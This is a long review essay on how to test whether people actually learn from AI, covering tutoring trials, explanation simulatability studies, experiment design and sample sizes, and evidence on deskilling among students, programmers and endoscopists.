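Training for legibility lowered accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the original system, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Their newer version uses a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier while keeping its answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver alone scored 57.0% and the two together scored 56.9%, while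 their own version of the original game scored 22.3%. They acknowledge that this last score may be low partly because they gave the original method no room to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their reward also requires only that the translation reach the same final answer as the solver, so the translator can take a different route. A different route is acceptable for checking an answer but misleading for someone who wants to learn how the solver found it. A legible solution gives a learner something to study, but only a reward like EDUARDO's measures whether the learner can then solve another problem.

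### Do these tutors help real students?

The studies that introduced TutorRL and EDUARDO report no results with real students. A language model is a convenient stand-in for a student, but it never gets tired, bored or annoyed. A trial in five British secondary schools suggests how much these differences matter.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained to teach. Human tutors checked every message before it went out and approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed. Pacing was the most common reason for edits (44%). LearnLM kept asking students to explain answers they had already got right, and some lost patience. EDUARDO's training, which used a simulated student that could not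 object, more than doubled its tutor's requests for justification.

Students in the British trial who made a mistake received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with the supervised LearnLM. After LearnLM, 66.2% answered the first question on the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The 95% interval for LearnLM's lead over the human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. Since supervisors could rewrite any of LearnLM's messages, the result applies to LearnLM with a supervisor.

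A larger trial found a benefit from lessons that included an AI tutor. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, followed 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Their test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

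Teachers planned these lessons, students worked in pairs, and each lesson ended with a class discussion. The trial measured the combined effect of all this and Gemini, so how much Gemini contributed is unknown. Students who were already good at maths gained more, and the researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading or computer skills held others back. A tutor trained on rewards from one simulated student cannot learn about such differences.

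Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave 770 high-school students in Taipei the same programming course and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made an effort. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

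The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, partly from a language model's reading of the student's chats and attempts, since asking for the answer suggests something different from asking about a concept. It then simulated many sequences of problems, picked the best, gave the student the first problem and repeated the process after each result. After five months, these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Everything else was the same, so the difference can be credited to the choice of problems. The algorithm also plans several problems ahead, which EDUARDO's tutor cannot do.

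*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the evidence for language-model tutors discouraging so far. It discusses a two-year randomised trial of the tutor Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, and cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 tutor limited to hints avoided the harm done by an unrestricted chatbot but taught students no more than a textbook and notes did.

Special training may matter less than researchers working on rewards assume. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 adults prepared for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. General-purpose models given two short prompts raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos did, which was about the same gain as expert human tutors produced. Some models achieved this despite scoring poorly on lesson planning and teaching style. No group practised without a tutor, so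 part of the gain may have come from the practice problems. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about EDUARDO's best scores, which also measure teaching style.

Some researchers are trying to make the simulated students more realistic. *PEARL* (2026) separates what its simulated student understands from what it decides to do. *StudentSim* (2026) trains its simulator on records of real students. Experts preferred the resulting tutor to one trained with rewards from an ordinary chatbot playing a student, but their preference doesn't show that students learn more from it. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) calls dependence on believable simulated students the field's most overlooked problem. A direct test would give real students either a tutor trained with simulated students or the same model before that training, then compare their results on new problems without help.

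### Teaching what no teacher knows

All of these tutors taught material that people already understand. School maths has official answers, and in the British trial LearnLM had notes on the misconception behind each wrong answer. Nobody has a list of the mistakes people make when they first meet one of AlphaZero's concepts, so a tutor would have to discover them from its first pupils.

EDUARDO's test would still work in some of these cases, because people can know an answer without knowing the reason for it. The retina researchers knew whether each photograph came from a man or a woman long before anyone could describe the difference. A tutor could discuss some photographs with a learner, and the researchers could then test the learner on others. For chess concepts, the positions that Schut and colleagues grouped under one concept vector could replace the paired maths problems, and an engine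 could check the moves.

The correctness gate is harder to apply here. A judge model can check a step in a school maths problem, but it cannot check a claim about why male and female retinas differ if no one has established the reason. A tutor might teach a false explanation that happens to lead to right answers, or one that works only for photographs from a particular camera. Researchers would first have to turn the explanation into measurements and test them on new data, as Delavari and colleagues did before they taught anyone.

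Legibility training has a similar limit, because Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answers to train their verifier. Developers could train it on solved problems and then use it on unsolved ones, but nobody knows how accurate it would be on those. The method also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, though it worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution at all. If so, a model may also have learned things that it cannot present in a form people can check.

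A tutor rewarded by a simulated student could also come to rely on explanations that work only for machines, like the synonym "lack". Developers would need to test the tutor's explanations on people during training, before it comes to rely on the machine-only kind.

The rule against giving away solutions may also need to change. A pupil can often work out a school method from hints because earlier lessons have taught its parts. Few players would find AlphaZero's queen retreat from hints, and the grandmasters in the chess study saw complete solutions before they tried new positions. A tutor for such material should probably show several full solutions, then give partial help, then let the learner work alone. To train one, developers would have to let the tutor give solutions at the start and base its reward on how well the learner solves the final problems unaided, which requires longer training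 episodes than EDUARDO has.

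## Testing whether a person has learned what the model knows

A model that solves a problem well may still be bad at passing on what it knows. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 118 participants, who first worked out problem-solving strategies with a language model and then had to carry out the solution without it. In the second phase, the model could help only through what participants had understood or remembered.

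People generally did better after working with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the relationship was inconsistent, with significant outliers. Shi and colleagues also found that how well knowledge transferred depended on behaviour and strategy. They conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for. Someone choosing a model to learn from can use benchmarks to make a shortlist, but then needs to test what people can do alone after using each model.

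This design avoids crediting a person with work the model did. But a person can remember a good plan and carry it out without knowing why it works, so a better model could raise scores just by supplying better plans. Giving people a new problem that needs the same method, with no second planning session, would help distinguish those who understand the plan from those who only remember it. A test beforehand would show who could already solve such problems.

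### Predicting the model's next answer

Researchers can test whether people understand the model itself by asking them to predict its behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a test called counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the person should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Researchers then put the changed question to the model and compare its answer with the prediction.

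In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Yet it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. The explanation was factually correct but misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

The test produces two scores. Let *C* be the set of changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer:

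precision = share of questions in *C* where the person's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*

Suppose researchers write ten changed questions. The explanation implies answers to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%, and the other four questions do not count. An explanation that applies only to pork would have low generality, because all the questions it covers are alike.

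On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards, so readers who relied on them mispredicted GPT-4 roughly one time in six. Newer models may do better, so the more lasting finding is that precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanation, although people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38 with each other. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

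A reader can mispredict a model's answer because their background knowledge differs from the model's, even when the explanation is sound. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can too. The model may answer otherwise only because it does not class pigs as omnivores. Chen and colleagues still told people to use their own background knowledge, because checking the model's for every question would take too long.

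Precision also doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people might have predicted the answers without it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor therefore answers once without the explanation and once with it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) did this with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers.

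| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the gain was two percentage points on 700 questions, or about 14 answers, which could be due to chance. Confidence, however, rose by more than one point. When the changed question reversed an assumption in the original, people did worse than a coin toss, answering 36% correctly before the explanation and 40% after.

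Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the changed question. Sometimes they misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

These tests use questions with short answers. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, but *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can still narrow down what the summary might say. A reader who learns that a model's summaries always include the key event can predict that its summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

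### Learning when to rely on an AI

Someone who uses an AI for advice needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, but may not need to predict its every answer. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people this. In their framework, a person should rely on the AI whenever their own expected error is at least as large as the AI's.

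Researchers built a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics, including football, politics and music. It was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, so the researchers knew exactly what people should learn about it, such as "the AI is bad at music".

In training, people answered each of nine questions themselves or let the AI answer it, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. Next they saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. The test had 15 more questions, without feedback. People could reread their rules but could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

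The researchers randomly assigned 150 crowd workers to three equal groups. One received this training. Another trained on examples chosen and highlighted by LIME, a common explanation tool. The third had no training but could see the AI's answers during the test.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the first group wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people", and 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

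| Group | Test score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Training, all | 58.2 |
| Training, accurate rules | 62.8 |
| Training, inaccurate rules | 53.5 |
| LIME training, all | 52.9 |
| No training, AI's answers visible | 57.6 |

People who wrote accurate rules scored about nine points higher than people who wrote inaccurate ones, but this does not prove that the rules caused the difference. The study did not assign who would understand and who would not, and careful workers may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Comparing the three original groups is fairer, and in that comparison the trained group did about as well as people who had no training but could see the AI's answers.

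Even among people with accurate rules, the AI was wrong on nearly half of the questions they gave it, so a test of this kind of knowledge should check what people do as well as what they can state.

### Carrying understanding to a second model

People who learn how one model works may assume that a related model works the same way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested a way to prevent this. Their models predicted disease risk or air pollution, and the explanation for each was a weighted sum of factors such as age and blood pressure. After learning the weights for one disease, people saw the weights for another as multiples of the old ones:

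new weight = scale × old weight

For example, the weight for age became 1.6 times as large when moving from diabetes to heart disease, while the weight for body mass index stayed similar. The method keeps as many of these multipliers as possible at 1, so people have fewer changes to remember.

The main experiment had 400 participants in four groups. For the second model, one group saw no explanation, and the others saw the first model's weights, the second model's weights, or the scales. People who saw the scales were best at judging how much each factor's influence changed. In the air pollution task, they also estimated the second weighted sum most accurately. In a smaller earlier study, people who saw no explanation for the heart disease model tended to reuse the diabetes weights. A transfer test should therefore include cases where the old rule gives the wrong answer.

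The participants' own ratings did not reflect most of this. In the disease task, the groups differed clearly in how well they remembered the second model's weights, but not in how helpful, easy or clear they found the explanations. The same happened in another experiment with 222 people, where the two models used partly different measurements.

Both experiments tested how well people understood the models, but the models may be wrong about the world. In the heart disease model, higher blood sugar lowered the predicted risk, although doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor. Someone who learned this weight would understand the model better but could be misinformed about heart disease. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations will pass on any false relationships a model has learned.

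### Why asking people is a poor test

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. People rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and they overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures.

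One possible cause is that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that asking an AI could have this effect, and predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using explanations of an AI model. They showed 107 crowd workers a model's predictions of whether borrowers would fail to repay loans, then added SHAP scores for how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The participants rated their understanding five times.

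| When they rated themselves | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 |

On average, participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought. Their ratings fell only after they saw their results, not after they answered the questions. Many evaluations ask for ratings straight after the explanation, when ratings in this study were highest.

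A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding does not reliably measure ignorance either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers these ratings. People who lower their rating may have become more cautious in general, without finding a gap in their knowledge of the topic being tested.

An explanation can also feel clear because of what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but misjudged what was left unspecified. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) warns that even good explanatory videos can make people think they understand more than they do.

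Ratings of trust have the same weakness. Truss and colleagues found that trust and perceived understanding rose, but they did not test actual understanding. The rise was about as large among the 75 participants who passed an attention check, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that stand-in tasks and subjective ratings can both mislead. If the aim is better decisions, predicting a model's output is a stand-in task, and researchers should test the decisions themselves. Confidence ratings are still worth collecting for each test answer, because they show whether people know which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

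### A protocol for a teaching experiment

The retina study by Delavari and colleagues could not show whether the presentation or the practice had taught people to tell male from female eyes. The following experiment would separate the two:

1. **Write down the claim and the main score in advance.** The claim here is that hearing about the five known differences improves accuracy on new pairs of photographs.
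2. **Give everyone a pre-test without help.** Prepare three sets of pairs, one for each test, and randomise the order in which each person gets them. Otherwise, one test may be easier than another by chance.
3. **Assign people to two groups at random.** Letting people choose would put the keener learners in one group.
4. **Give both groups equal practice.** Everyone does the same 50 pairs with the same feedback. One group also hears about the five differences. The other gets an empty explanation, such as an equally long talk on the anatomy of the eye that does not mention them.
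5. **Test everyone on new photographs, without the AI, notes or feedback.** This is the near-transfer test. It should include photographs from another clinic and pairs where one of the five signs points the wrong way.
6. **Test everyone again after about a month.** Use the third set of pairs, with no practice beforehand, and try to reach everyone who took part.
7. **Compare the two groups with each other.** A rise within one group could come from practice alone.

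The choice of comparison group depends on the question. A group that gets no lesson shows whether the lesson as a whole helps, while a group that gets equal practice but no explanation shows whether the explanation adds anything. To test whether conversing with a chatbot matters, researchers could have the comparison group read the same facts as plain text.

### How many people the experiment needs

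The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much people's scores vary. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *D*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *D* is the difference between the groups' true averages. The 1.96 gives a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *D*.

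In the retina study, people reached about 66% after training. Suppose practice alone would bring them to 61%, so *D* is 5 percentage points, and suppose *s* is 10 points on a test of 100 pairs. Then

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 25 = 62.7

The experiment needs 63 people per group, or 126 in total, for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Gaviria and Corredor give almost the same number, 64 per group, for a difference of 0.49 standard deviations.

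The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

- If a fifth of the participants miss the retest, the researchers need to recruit 79 per group.
- If the true difference is 2.5 points, they need 251.
- If pre-test scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them reduces the number from 63 to about 41.
- If the test has only 20 pairs, luck affects each person's score more, and the number rises to about 120.

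A small pilot can give a better estimate of *s*. When there are too few experts for groups of this size, as with chess grandmasters, researchers can use a crossover design to compare each person with themselves.

### What simulated learners can replace

Language models can replace people in some parts of this work. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, and people who had passed an exam on the instructions, which answer, if any, an explanation implied. The task was to judge what follows from a text. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

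Language models are much worse substitutes for ordinary readers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, but raised people's by only two. A developer who tested explanations only on these models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

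Mozannar and colleagues used a simpler simulated learner, which remembered each training example and applied its lesson to similar questions. This let them compare many ways of choosing examples before paying anyone to take part. After 30 examples, the simulated learner's accuracy was 6.4 points below the best possible. The gap grew to 13.5 points when the method for choosing examples had no information about which questions the learner tended to get wrong, which suggests that it is useful to find out learners' weaknesses first. But the simulation assumed that learners draw the intended kind of lesson from each example, and half of the real people did not.

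Simulated learners are therefore most useful for preparing an experiment with people. Researchers can use them to find ambiguous questions, compare many drafts of a lesson and check whether someone could pass the test without the lesson. With a masked post-test like EDUARDO's, they can also measure how much of the score depends on rereading the tutor's words. But simulations can't show whether people will believe a wrong explanation or forget the lesson within a month, and running more of them doesn't reduce the number of people the final experiment needs.

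### Testing knowledge that no examiner has

As in the retina study, an examiner needs the correct answers but not the reasons behind them. For questions about a model's behaviour, the model's outputs are the answers. For questions about the world, the answers can come from records or a program that checks a proof. When no answer exists yet, learners can write down predictions, which researchers can check once the outcome is known.

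Researchers can also first try out a teaching method on knowledge they have planted. Mozannar and colleagues decided where their AI would fail, so they could check whether the rules people came up with were correct. A method that cannot teach a planted rule is unlikely to teach one that nobody knows.

Testing is hardest when the model is the only source of answers about the world. Marking grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's moves is reasonable, because AlphaZero plays better than any person. But marking answers against a medical model would give full marks to someone who had learned the model's mistakes, such as the blood sugar weight in the heart disease model.

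Researchers can reduce this risk by using cases where the model and experienced doctors disagree. They would ask trained and untrained people to judge these cases, then compare the judgements with what happened to the patients. If the trained people agree with the model more often but are no more accurate, they have learned to imitate the model. If they are also more accurate, they have learned something from the model about the disease that doctors usually miss.

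## Checking whether people who work with AI understand less

Testing people without the AI can show what they learned from it, and also what they failed to learn or lost because it did the work. Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves, such as using a calendar to remember an appointment. It usually improves results while the tool is available, so any harm appears only once the tool is taken away.

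How much people remember after offloading work to a tool depends partly on what they expect. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes three earlier experiments with 172 participants each. Offloading helped people with the task but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, this drop almost disappeared, even though they still had to offload. They could use the tool and remember the material, but apparently did both only when they had a reason to.

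### Three effects and how to measure them

People who use AI may do better work with it, fail to learn a new skill, or lose a skill they had.

| Effect | Whom to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Better work with the tool | Anyone | The same task with and without AI |
| Failure to learn | People who lack the skill | Unaided scores after practice with AI and after practice without it |
| Loss of a skill | People who have the skill | The change in unaided scores among AI users and among non-users over the same period |

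A study of skill loss needs a comparison group of non-users because performance also changes for reasons other than AI use. Suppose AI users' unaided scores fall from 80 to 74 over a year, while non-users' scores fall from 80 to 78. The best estimate is then that AI use caused 4 points of the 6-point drop, since non-users lost 2 points without it.

Failure to learn a skill is easier to miss than loss of one, because there is no earlier score to compare with. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators call this failure "never-skilling" when it happens to trainees who rely on AI from the beginning.

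Companies' records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. The records cover millions of people but do not show whether anyone is learning, while experiments can measure learning but only in small groups. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. The paper argues that the available data could not show whether AI is eroding learning at scale, but does not claim that this is already happening.

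### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 in school mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. It covered four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, and the rest without AI.

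An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss but did not improve unaided scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped students learn.

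The main rival explanation is that GPT-4 still made mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so some students may have practised wrong methods. If so, a more accurate chatbot would do less harm.

### Giving up sooner

Newer experiments make that explanation less likely to be the whole story. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems to solve. Half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and get an accurate reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

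| | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after AI | 57% | 20% |
| Experiment 1, no AI | 74% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, after AI | 71% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment's estimate of the effect was too high. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this check by copying answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

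How people used the AI mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and when they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI, and those who had it but didn't use it solved 89%. All the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

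Lower motivation may also explain much of the overall result. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, could skip any problem, and had just lost a convenient tool. Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The experiments show that people did worse right after losing the AI and, at least in the first experiment, gave up more often, but not whether the effect lasts until the next day.

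*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants took a test without AI, practised with AI help available on request, then took another test without AI. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse on the second test.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

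The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Both figures show a large difference, about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

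The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more errors while working and had to fix them alone, so they got more practice at debugging.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
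| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups scored about as well as people without AI, or better, so these ways of working seem to have preserved learning. Asking only about concepts was almost as fast as letting the assistant do everything. However, the groups are very small and nobody assigned people to them. A curious programmer may both ask more questions and learn more from any task.

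A different weakness of the main result is that, despite the random assignment, six people in the group without AI got full marks on an earlier quiz about this type of programming, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took on a warm-up task, which hardly changed the result. But the warm-up did not involve this type of programming, so the adjustment may not correct for the difference. The final quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the instructions to work as fast as possible may have encouraged people to delegate to the AI.

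### The brain-recording study

The most famous study is weaker evidence than any of these experiments. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

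In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results, and they doubt that others could reproduce the analysis. Even if the recordings are sound, one would expect less brain activity in people who are doing less of the writing. Only the last session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it, could show a lasting effect, and it had just 18 participants. The poor recall is easier to interpret, but it concerns one essay, not the ability to write.

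### Colonoscopies without AI

Evidence about losing an existing skill comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was then on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

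Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths.

But Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were much busier and may have been seeing different patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. No group of doctors worked through the same months without AI, so the study cannot separate the AI's effect from these changes.

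Other details also call for caution:

- With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is still below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates. So would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.
- The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary period, whatever tools people use.
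- The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are the most dangerous kind, did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about the study. The reply appears with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

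| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was reliably better or worse after the AI than before it, once differences between patients were accounted for. This does not rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. With about 17 months more practice by the last phase than in the first, the less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve, so the lack of a reliable change could hide some harm.

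Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention when they are used to having help and recover once it is gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors' performance would have fallen because they were less attentive, not because they had lost skill. Patients examined on days without AI would still be worse off.

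The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

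Of the three colonoscopy results, one is worrying but has a serious rival explanation, and the other two are more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Developers and their own code

Programmers used to understand their code because they had to write it. An AI agent can now write all of it, and the programmer may do no more than describe the task and accept the result. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) calls the understanding that developers lose in this way "cognitive debt", a term Kosmyna uses with a different meaning. The loss becomes a problem when somebody has to repair or extend the program.

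*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 54 computer science students who built a small web game. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of general example code, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. None of the students knew they would be tested afterward.

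Agent users built better games and finished faster. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. In a second task, everyone had to add features using only the chatbot. Agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among people whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

The questions partly tested memory. Half of them asked which pieces of code were in the student's files, and someone who has typed a line is more likely to remember it. Agent users also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for. But there was no clear gap on questions about how the game would behave if the code changed, and those questions are the closest to what a developer needs to know when repairing code.

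Most students used the agent with little effort. About 79% of their prompts copied the task's requirements. Students who at some point translated a requirement into technical terms answered 74% of the questions correctly, while those who copied answered 65% correctly. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78%, while those who sometimes sent a new prompt without reviewing the last changes scored 62%. The students who approved changes file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, so careful review may not be the reason they scored higher. Their average was still below the chatbot group's.

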